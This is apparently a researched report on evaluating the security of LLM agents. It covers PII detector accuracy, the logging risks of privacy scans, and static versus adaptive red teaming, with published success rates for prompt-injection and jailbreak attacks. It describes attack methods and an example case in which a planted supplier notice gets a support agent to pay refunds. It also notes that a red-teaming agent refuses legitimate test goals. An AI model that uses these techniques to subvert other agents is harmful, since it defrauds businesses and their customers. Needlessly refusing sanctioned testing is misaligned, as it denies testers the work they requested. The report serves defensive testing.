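*Precision* is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the personal data in a text that it finds. *Mind the Gap: Robustness Risks in PII Detection Systems* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared three tools on tidy sentences and on messy ones with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) independently tested a free detector released by OpenAI. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the developers' own results for that detector. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, on text full of harmless numbers.

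| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | Tidy / messy | 68% / 68% | 85% / 71% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Presidio | Tidy / messy | 76% / 74% | 89% / 78% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Tidy / messy | 93% / 92% | 92% / 79% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring | 25% | 75% | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |
| Privacy Filter | General, developer's test | 97% | 98% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
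| Privacy Filter | Customer support | 46% | 84% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Financial | 64% | 49% | Uppala |

The rows are not directly comparable because Zafar and Nowaczyk accepted any overlap with the right text, de Bourcy and colleagues counted individual tokens after correcting the benchmark's labels, and Uppala required exact boundaries. The customer-support result is still a better guide for the retailer than the developer's headline figures, and it implies that more than half the alerts could be false.

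Results also vary widely by type of data, which the totals don't show. On messy text, Presidio found every US social security number but only 70% of card numbers. Qwen2.5-3B found 54% of card numbers because it labelled many as social security numbers. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors in 25 languages. For the most sensitive details, which include health information and dates of birth, recall was 7% for Presidio, 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For partial details, such as initials or the last digits of a number, recall was 2%, 78% and 84%, respectively.

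Missing context lowers recall sharply. De Bourcy and colleagues found that Privacy Filter caught 92% of phone numbers when a description came before the number, but 32% when the number stood alone. If a customer asks for someone's phone number and the agent replies with only the digits, the scanner should give the detector both the question and the reply.

Published results for other scripts conflict. Uppala reports F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of about 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian, while the model card reports 0.88 for Arabic and 0.90 for Russian. Uppala tested the filter on names in general texts, where it scored only 0.40 even in English. The model card's scores come from a test on invented personal data. The filter is also meant to find private people, so it may ignore the names of public figures, which Uppala's test counts as misses. Neither test shows how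 well the filter would work on the retailer's Arabic support chats.

A benchmark's labels can affect measured recall as much as the detector does. Hsu and Berlin scored the same output against two sets of labels for one benchmark, and the share of social security numbers found was 92% under their own labels and 24% under the original ones. The original labels included many numbers with nothing nearby to show what they were.

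When leaks are rare, most alerts can be false even if the false-alarm rate is very low. Hsu and Berlin set each category's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of real chat conversations. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 replies could raise ten false alarms for phone numbers alone. If the replies contained five real leaks and the detector found them all, two-thirds of its alerts would be false.

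### Real people and invented records

A detector finds text that looks like personal data. If an attacker asks the retailer's agent for Maria Lopez's address, the agent may invent a believable one, and the detector will flag it just as it would flag her real address.

The scanner can tell them apart only by finding their source. For a planted customer, it searches for the exact canary. For other records, it can check the agent's trace to see whether a document or tool supplied the value, then compare the value with the retailer's customer database. This comparison should run inside the retailer's network so the scanning vendor doesn't receive the database.

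A match on one field, such as a phone number or a common name, is weak evidence. Suppose the retailer has two million customers with different nine-digit phone numbers. Of the billion possible numbers, about two in every 1,000 would belong to some customer, but the chance that an invented number belongs to the customer the attacker named is one in a billion. The scanner should therefore look for the right combination of name and number.

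When a cloud model produces a record that isn't in the retailer's database, the record may still describe a real person from the model's training data. Asking again can help, because invented details often change between replies, but a model can also repeat the same invention. A checksum doesn't help, as the test card number shows. If nobody can trace the record, the report should call it unverified instead of counting it as a confirmed leak or dismissing it. The scanner should also separate data that a reply discloses from data it only mentions hypothetically, as Vats and colleagues do in their benchmark's labels.

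### The scan's own logs

A successful privacy attack copies personal data into the scanner's records. garak logs every prompt and reply, and saves the successful attacks in a second file. If the retailer tested with real customers' data, that second file would contain data the agent should have protected, along with the prompts that extract it. The judge's logs, the final report and monitoring software may also contain copies. Users can choose to have garak send findings to a public vulnerability database, so someone has to check the findings for personal data first.

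Running a PII detector over the logs reduces the problem, but at the 84% recall that Uppala measured on customer-support text, it would miss about 160 of every 1,000 personal details. Removing the details also removes the evidence that a leak was real. The retailer can instead replace each value with its type and a keyed hash (a code computed with a secret key), which lets staff confirm a match later without storing the value. An ordinary hash would not protect a phone number, because anyone could hash every possible number until one matched.

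Using invented customer records avoids most of this. If a test must use real records, the retailer should decide before the scan who may read the full logs and when to delete them, including vendors' copies.

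## How does adaptive red teaming work?

All the tests described so far can use either fixed attacks or adaptive ones. The retailer's tester can plant one version of the supplier's notice and record whether the agent pays, or rewrite the notice after each failure and try again. In outline, the two procedures are:

```
STATIC TEST SUITE
for each prompt in fixed_list:
    reply = target(prompt)
    record judge(prompt, reply)

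ADAPTIVE ATTACKER
for each goal:
    strategy = starting_strategy
    while queries remain and goal not achieved:
        candidates = propose(goal, strategy)
        replies    = target(candidates)
        scores     = judge(goal, candidates, replies)
        best       = select(candidates, scores)
        strategy   = update(strategy, best, replies)
    record whether goal achieved, and queries used
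```

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that most adaptive attacks on language models follow a loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating, whether a program or a person runs it.

Suppose the tester starts with five versions of the supplier's notice. The agent ignores four of them, but after reading the fifth it looks up an order before stopping. The attacker keeps the fifth version and writes five more like it. This works only if the score shows partial progress. If a paid refund scored 1 and everything else scored 0, all five would score 0 and the attacker would have no reason to prefer the fifth.

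A filter that blocks every attempt causes the same problem. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a test platform that avoids this by still running blocked attacks on the target and scoring the replies, without delivering them. The retailer could do this on its own servers, where it controls the filter, but not behind a cloud provider's filter that it can't switch off.

In a static suite, a wrong verdict from the judge affects only the report, but in the adaptive loop it also steers the attacker's next attempt.

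### What a static suite is good for

An adaptive test can take many more model calls than a static suite. Sending 500 fixed prompts takes 500 calls to the target and requires no attacker model. An adaptive test of 50 goals, with up to 100 attempts each, could take 5,000 calls to the target and as many to the attacker model.

A fixed set of prompts also makes the test repeatable. If the retailer sends the same prompts to last month's agent and this month's, it can compare the results prompt by prompt. An adaptive attacker would send different prompts to each version, so a rise in the attack success rate from 10% to 15% might come from the change in prompts rather than a change in the agent.

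This makes fixed prompts good for catching regressions, where something that used to work stops working. Besides a provider's model updates, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) lists revised prompt templates and updated documents as changes that can alter an application's behaviour. The retailer can run a few hundred fixed prompts after each of these changes and save adaptive tests for major releases.

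### Types of attacker and the access they need

Attackers differ mainly in how they choose the next attempt, and their method determines what access they need to the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish full access to the model's weights, access to its output scores or probabilities, and access only to its final output.

| Attacker | How it chooses the next attempt | Access needed | Managed API | Own servers |
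|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Calculates which changes of wording would make a harmful reply more likely | Weights | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains the attacker model on the scores of its earlier attempts | Text | Yes | Yes |
| Guided search | A language model rewrites the attempts that scored best | Text, though probabilities help | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn conversation | Chooses the next message from the target's last reply | Text, in a session that keeps its history | Yes | Yes |
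| Human | Uses judgement and knowledge of the application | Text | Yes | Yes |

Gradient-based attacks are the only ones in the table that can't be run through a managed API. They also need many queries. GCG, a well-known example, uses 256,000 (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable on language models, because text changes in discrete steps and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

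A suffix found this way sometimes works on other models too. The retailer could therefore optimise one on its open-weight model and send it to the cloud model, but it would be testing the cloud model with a fixed prompt, because the search did not adapt to that model.

Reinforcement learning needs access to the attacker model's weights but not the target's, so it can be used against a target through an API. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses this kind of automated red teaming to find weaknesses in its browser agent.

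Guided search can run on text alone, but probabilities give it a finer signal. Two prompts may both get refusals, while the probabilities show that one came closer to an answer. A filter's confidence scores can help in the same way, and Nasr and colleagues gave them to their search attacker when testing filters. The retailer should check that an API returns probabilities before choosing a method that depends on them.

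Three methods from 2023 and 2024 still appear in many scanners. In PAIR, an attacker model repeatedly refines one prompt based on the target's replies. TAP extends this to a tree of alternative prompts and drops the unpromising branches. Crescendo starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the forbidden request over several turns.

According to *AJAR* (2026), test software for conversational attackers has to manage branching histories, failed lines of attack and selective rewrites, as well as prompts and scores. Some of this requires returning to an earlier point in a conversation, which the retailer's website doesn't allow. The attacker has to start a new session instead and repeat the opening messages, which the agent may answer differently.

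Human testers can use any text interface and notice things that nobody programmed an automated attacker to look for. For example, a tester who has worked in retail might disguise an attack as a corrected invoice, knowing that suppliers often send them. However, Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red teaming as too slow and labour-intensive for frequent or large-scale tests, and say it can be inconsistent.

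### Adaptive Instruction Composition

An attacker model that learns by trial and error often settles on a narrow range of attacks. WildTeaming, a method from 2024, gets more variety by picking harmful requests and jailbreak tactics at random from a large collection and telling an attacker model to combine them. However, it doesn't learn from its successes. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), by Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the US bank Capital One, keeps the collection but replaces the random choice with a learned one.

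The collection has 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, such as role-play or a fictional setting. One request and one tactic can combine in about 672 million ways, and a run has only 10,000 trials, so the method has to generalise to combinations it has never tried. Each trial goes as follows:

1. The program draws 500 combinations at random.
2. It represents each request and tactic by ten numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
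3. A neural network with only 2,201 weights predicts the score of each combination and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
4. The program picks one combination, as described below.
5. The attacker model writes an attack from it, and the target replies.
6. A judge model assesses the reply, and the program adjusts the network's weights to fit the verdict.

The reward is the judge's verdict alone, and nothing in it measures variety. Variety comes from the way the program picks a combination, which is called Thompson sampling. For each of the 500 combinations, the program draws a random score from a normal distribution and then takes the combination with the highest draw. The mean of the distribution, μ, is the network's prediction, and the variance is

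σ² = λ gᵀ U⁻¹ g

where g records how sensitive the prediction is to each of the network's weights, U accumulates the same information from past trials, and λ is a number the tester sets. A combination unlike any the program has tried has a large σ, so it sometimes gets the highest draw despite a modest prediction.

Suppose a familiar combination has a prediction of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one has a prediction of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The unfamiliar one gets the higher draw about one time in four. If λ were 100 times smaller and nothing else changed, both standard deviations would be ten times smaller, and the unfamiliar one would almost never win. The program also never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so it can't raise its score by repeating one good attack.

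Zymet and colleagues compared WildTeaming's random choice with a "subtle" setting of their own method, which has a high λ and explores more, and an "aggressive" setting, which has a low λ. The table gives the attack success rate by attempt over 10,000 trials, with the number of different requests among the successes in brackets.

| Target | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
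| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting produced nearly three times as many successful attacks as the subtle one but covered fewer requests. Its 4,500 successes came from 1,052 requests, more than four each, and its attacks were less varied. A team that wants to find a model's weakest areas quickly might prefer this setting, while one collecting varied examples for safety training would probably prefer the subtle setting, whose successful attacks were about as varied as WildTeaming's.

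Training the network on one model also helped it attack another. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive setting succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama-3-70B with no further training, compared with 8.8% for random choice and 45.0% after training on Llama-3-70B itself. The retailer could therefore train an attacker on its own servers and then use it on the cloud model, where every call costs money. But all the models in the experiment had open weights, so the saving on a commercial model is unknown.

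In a separate test on 400 HarmBench requests, the method achieved 93.4% of the goals on Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best published result among competing methods. It had up to 150 attempts at each goal, enough to produce a 93.4% success rate if each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success. Those attempts don't include the 10,000 earlier trials on the same model that were used to train the network.

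A run against WildTeaming took 10 to 12 hours and 70 to 120 GPU-hours, depending on the target. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that their main judge, Llama Guard 2, may have labeled some harmful responses safe and some safe responses harmful. They tested three models, all from 2024 or earlier, and no agents. The method relies on a list of known tactics, so it is better at finding which of them work on a target than at inventing new ones. To use it on the support agent, the retailer would have to replace the general list of harmful requests with goals such as obtaining refunds and customer addresses.

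### Agents that run attacks from a plain-language goal

Someone has to choose among the many available methods, configure them and read the results. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent built by their security company, Dreadnode, to do this work. The operator types an objective in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 transforms (ways to rewrite a prompt, such as translating or encoding it) and 130 scorers. It then writes a script, runs it and reports the findings. If the operator then asks for a multi-turn attack, the agent keeps the same target and goal.

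Methods such as TAP already adapt their prompts to the target's replies. The agent adds an outer loop that can change methods when one fails.

In the case study, the agent attacked Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. It tried 68 goals, all involving harmful content or bias, with TAP, Crescendo and a third method called GAP. It combined these methods with four transforms and also ran them without any. The operator wrote no code, and the agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, using 7,727 trials.

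The study reports an attack success rate of 85%, but it counts only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, with 20 as partial jailbreaks and 253 as refusals. The 85% seems to come from the 573 findings the platform recorded, which equal 85% of 674. Of these findings, 421 scored at least 0.5 out of 1, which matches the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The other 152 scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so they were probably attacks that the study also counts as refusals. The 59.5% is the better figure for a buyer comparing this result with another scanner's.

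The rates for individual methods must have yet another denominator, because they are 100% for Crescendo and GAP and 96% for TAP, which can't average 85%. The numbers of trials are more informative. TAP averaged 25.4 trials per goal, Crescendo 9.4 and GAP 8.6, so the choice of method can nearly triple the number of trials in a test.

Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts, so the study shows that the agent can run many attacks quickly but not that it picks good ones. The three hours covered only a small part of the catalogue, and the researchers estimate that a comprehensive test would take days. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so the scores have no independent check unless a person reviews them.

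Dheekonda told Help Net Security in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the attacking agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because its underlying model classifies the objective as harmful. A scan report should list such goals as untested so that readers don't mistake the attacker's refusal for the target's resistance.

Other agents attack targets that use tools. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that its attacker typically needed two to five rounds to succeed in a simulated customer-management system, and that no single strategy was best everywhere. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in chat models in *OpenRT*, where one multi-turn method succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5% of the time and another 90.5%. A retailer that tried only the weaker method would have thought the model almost immune. In *AutoRISE* (2026),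 an agent rewrites the attack strategy's code instead of just choosing a strategy from a catalogue.

### Library scans and agent scans

Commercial platforms may sell fixed and adaptive tests as separate scans. Palo Alto Networks' *Scans* describes three types. A library scan sends attacks from the company's collection, an agent scan has a language model write attacks and adapt them to the replies, and a custom scan sends prompts the customer uploads.

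The agent scan can run without information from the customer. It first sends the target questions about its purpose, then chooses its own goals and attacks. For the retailer, it might find from a few questions that the agent handles orders, then try to obtain another customer's address. The customer can also supply details such as the base model, the system prompt and particular goals. Palo Alto Networks calls a scan with full details, including the system prompt, "white box" testing. Nasr and colleagues use the same term for access to the model's weights, so a buyer should ask which kind of access a "white box" scan had.

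Both the library scan and the agent scan produce an overall risk score, but they calculate it differently. The library score depends on the findings from the fixed attacks, whose severity the company's experts assign by judgement. The agent score depends on how many of the goals the attacker achieved and how many techniques it needed. If the retailer gets 20 from a library scan and 45 from an agent scan, the difference doesn't measure how much adaptation helped.

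Two library scans may not be comparable either, because the company constantly updates the library. To measure a change in the agent, the retailer needs a fixed set of prompts, which it can keep as a custom prompt set.

### Turning a finding into a regression test

Suppose the adaptive attacker finds a version of the supplier's notice that gets the agent to pay. The retailer can turn it into a permanent test in four steps:

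1. **Replay it.** Staff run the attack 20 times in a clean test environment and record how often it works, since a single success may have been luck.
2. **Save the conditions.** They store the notice with the customer's question and the full record of the agent's configuration.
3. **Fix the check.** They define success as a refund in the payment log.
4. **Schedule it.** The test runs after every change to the model, prompt, filter or documents.

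*MobileJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, similarly turns weaknesses found during testing into new tasks. It adds a task only after validating the check for success and the task's behaviour in the phone's interface.

The success rate in step 1 determines how many times the retailer needs to replay the attack after a fix. If the attack worked in 30% of replays before the fix, a single failure afterwards is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the attack already failed 70% of the time. If the fix had no effect, ten failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time.

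Conversations are harder to save because the agent may answer the first message differently after an update, and the attacker's saved second message may then no longer make sense. When the retailer tests the model directly, it can include the old replies in the conversation history. It can't do that on the website, so it should save the attacker's goal and settings along with the messages, then rerun the attacker.

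On Palo Alto Networks' platform, users can add saved prompts to a custom set. The company's models first infer each prompt's goal, which can take up to ten minutes. Staff should check this goal, because a wrong one could make the scan look for the wrong kind of failure.

Once developers know about a test, they can make the agent pass it without making the agent much safer. They might block a distinctive phrase from the attack, or train the model on that exact attack. *CWE-bench* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary software, where a patch can stop the known exploit but leave variants of it open. The test can still show whether the old attack has started working again, but it is no longer good evidence of how the agent would handle a new one.

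Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that train models on collections of attacks, and found that new attacks bypassed all three. They note that in earlier work on image classifiers, training gave meaningful protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it trained. OpenAI's process for its browser agent is closer to this. According to ITPro, the company keeps training updated agents against its best automated attacker and prioritises the attacks that currently succeed.

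The retailer can check whether a fix is too narrow by holding some attacks back. Suppose the attacker writes 40 working variants of the notice, and the retailer gives 20 to its developers and hides the rest. After the fix, none of the developers' 20 works, so the regression tests all pass, but the agent still pays out on 12 of the hidden 20. If the developers then use those 12 to improve the fix, the attacker has to write new variants for the next check.

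## How much more does adaptive testing find?

Adaptive attackers succeed far more often than fixed prompts in most published comparisons, but they usually also get more tries. If the retailer sends its agent one version of the supplier's notice and then lets an attacker try 800 others, the attacker may succeed simply because it had more tries. The evidence that adaptive tests find more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adaptation is the reason.

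### Twelve defences

In work presented at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose from four kinds of attacker (gradient-based, reinforcement learning, guided search and human), using the ones they thought most likely to beat each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

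Their tests on AgentDojo allow the most direct comparison. They used 80 pairs, each made up of a user task and an attacker's goal. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's message that imitates an important note from the user. The search attacker could make up to 800 queries for each pair. The success rates below are the share of pairs where the attack succeeded, and the median counts only the pairs where the search succeeded.

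| Model | Added defence | Fixed message | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

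MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist prompt injection. They reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, close to the 5% that Nasr and colleagues measured. The fixed message succeeds one-sixth as often against MetaSecAlign as against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search attacker succeeds almost equally often against both.

GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than the other models, so its 0% was somewhat informative. But a retailer that relied on the fixed message would have concluded that the model was immune, even though the search succeeded on three-quarters of the pairs.

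The defences also differ in ways that testing with the fixed message does not show. Spotlighting, which uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, made almost no difference to the search attacker. PIGuard cut the attacker's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

One old message doesn't represent a static test suite well. A scanner may send hundreds of different prompts, and some might have worked on GPT-5 Mini. The 75-point gap is therefore between a single well-known attack and a long search. The retailer can't use it to estimate how much an adaptive attacker would add to the findings of a good, recent suite.

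### What the attackers had to work with

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. They also gave some attackers information that an outsider might lack, such as the filters' confidence scores. A customer who attacks the retailer's cloud version would see only whether the message got through.

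Information about the defence also made attacks more successful. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as caused by an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with information about how it worked. A realistic rate for the retailer depends on how much an attacker could learn about its defences.

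The rates cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because a different benchmark and attacker might have produced different rates. For example, reinforcement learning achieved 100% against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, but on HarmBench instead of AgentDojo.

The researchers also left out defences such as CaMeL that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads outside content. In most of the chosen pairs, no wording of the attack would have worked against such a defence, because the planted text could not change which tools the agent called. The study therefore shows that prompts, training on past attacks and filters gave much less protection than their developers had measured, but not that a patient attacker beats every design.

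### People and automated attackers

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

People and the search attacker both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attacker succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because usually a few hundred of them attacked each scenario independently, and one success by anybody counted. The search had a single run of up to 800 queries, and the researchers expect that several fresh runs would have raised its score.

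Individual results are much closer to the search's. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. People put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, so a gap of two scenarios is weak evidence that a skilled person is better than the search.

The competition also shows why a success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. Only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with a defence that repeats the user's request after the outside content, but participants still beat that challenge, as they did every other challenge in the competition.

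For the retailer, a few outside testers would probably find some weaknesses that an automated scan misses, especially if they know how suppliers and refunds work. The 100% figure doesn't mean one tester would find every weakness.

### Counting later rounds

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how the success rate grows as an attacker keeps trying. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as a support agent drafting replies to customers' tickets and an assistant reviewing expense claims. An attacker model had up to 15 rounds to get one forbidden output from the target. The target started a new session each round, but the attacker had a record of its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback. A customer who keeps opening new chats with a retailer's support agent has much the same advantage, but without the scorer's feedback.

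Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target. Each scenario was run five times for every pairing of attacker and target, for a total of 945 runs. The table shows the share of runs in which the attacker had succeeded by each round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
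| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Jain and colleagues report slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The rates were still rising when the runs ended at round 15.

A scan that counted only the first round would have found almost nothing. The first round differs from a static suite, though, because the attacker model wrote a new opening message for each run. It may have opened with a mild attack because it had more rounds left, so a fixed list of strong attacks might have done better.

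The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. The support-ticket scenario produced 30 of the 108 successes, while six scenarios produced none. The support-ticket check counted any drafted reply that contained the attacker's referral code as a success, even a reply to the attacker's own ticket, which is a small harm compared with a stolen refund. None of the targets had tools, so the rates don't predict how often an agent with tools would pay someone.

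Starting a new session each round helped the attacker. In a separate test on three scenarios, the attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 runs (57%) when the target had no access to earlier rounds, and in 17 of 54 (31%) when it did. With that access, the target may have recognised a repeated attack. This matters to the retailer because its agent cannot detect a pattern across ten chats unless another part of the system tracks them.

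The rates in finance were much higher from the start. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) sent nine open-weight models 989 prompts about fraud, market abuse and similar misconduct. If a model resisted a prompt, an attacker model continued the conversation for up to four more rounds. A panel of three judge models decided whether each reply gave harmful, usable instructions.

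The attacker's first prompt succeeded in 53 to 92% of cases, depending on the model. Within five rounds, the attacker had succeeded in 80 to 99.5%. Nemotron-3-Nano's rate rose the most, from 53.3%, the lowest of any model on the first prompt, to 95.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate rose from 59.4% to 80.1%. A bank choosing between these two models on their first-round scores would have picked Nemotron-3-Nano, even though it was less resistant to repeated attacks.

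A bank should not expect these rates from its own chatbot. The system prompt told the target to play a former trader who explains financial crime frankly and without moral judgement, which invites the replies the judges were looking for. The attacker also read the judges' comments after each round, which a real customer would not see.

### Developers' own figures

Some developers now publish how often prompt injection succeeds against their models. Anthropic's system cards (reports that accompany new models) include success rates for different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan, a security company with an automated adaptive attacker called Shade, provides part of the testing.

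The rates depend heavily on what the model is doing. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat later reported that Shade's attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time on a single attempt, or 2.09% with safeguards. For its browser tests, Anthropic used professional red-teamers in 129 web environments that it had kept out of training.

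Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. On Gray Swan's general injection benchmark, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces these rates:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
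| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% |

The comparison comes from the developer of the best-scoring model, although an outside company built the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 5.5, says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

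Smaller models can be less resistant to attack than larger ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's bigger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. If the retailer moves its agent to a cheaper model from the same developer, it can't assume the larger model's score still applies.

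OpenAI tests with GPT-Red, an attacker it trained by self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attack attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, as did 3.77% of indirect ones. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because they are per attempt, while Anthropic's are for 15 attempts, and because the two companies used different attackers and environments.

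A long run of failed attacks on one application is also weak evidence about another. Willison (2026) describes an email agent, built on Opus 4.6 with written rules against injection, that withstood 6,000 attempts. He still advises against using such a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. When the same model controlled a graphical interface, injections usually succeeded by the 200th attempt.

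### More attempts or better attempts?

Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success without any adaptation. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one success over 100 attempts. A sceptic could attribute most of the results above to repetition alone.

The formula is a rough check because it assumes that every goal is equally easy, and in practice some are much harder than others. Suppose half the goals have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half are impossible. The average chance is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has achieved only about 43% of the goals. Differences in difficulty therefore make the real success rate lower than the formula predicts. If a measured rate is higher than predicted, the attacker must have improved or at least avoided repeating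 failed attempts. A lower rate is possible whether or not the attacker did either.

The next table applies the formula to the published results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | First attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
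| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, finance | 53.3% | 5 | 98% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, finance | 59.4% | 5 | 99% | 80.1% |
| *Adaptive Adversaries*, all models | 0.3% | 15 | 5% | 11.4% |

Only the last row is above the value the formula gives. In the other rows, repeated attempts on goals of varying difficulty would be enough to explain the rise. The attackers may still have adapted, but these figures can't show that adaptation helped.

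For Opus 4.5, it isn't even clear that the attacker was adaptive. VentureBeat attributes the figures to adaptive campaigns in coding environments, while The Decoder attributes the same figures to a Gray Swan benchmark. The contents page of the model's system card lists that benchmark separately from the tests against adaptive attackers.

The result in the last row rests on only three first-round successes in 945 runs, so the 5% could easily be too low. The next two rounds are more informative. They produced 32 more successes, compared with about six expected at the first round's rate. The success rate rose after the first reply, though a gentle opening message could explain part of the increase.

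### Comparisons with equal budgets

To isolate the effect of adaptation, a tester has to give two attackers the same goals, target, judge and number of queries, and let only one of them see the target's replies. With the supplier's notice, an attacker model could write 100 versions in advance in one test. In the other, the same model would write each version after reading the agent's response to the previous one. Both attackers should see their own earlier attempts, because the one without replies might otherwise send nearly the same notice 100 times.

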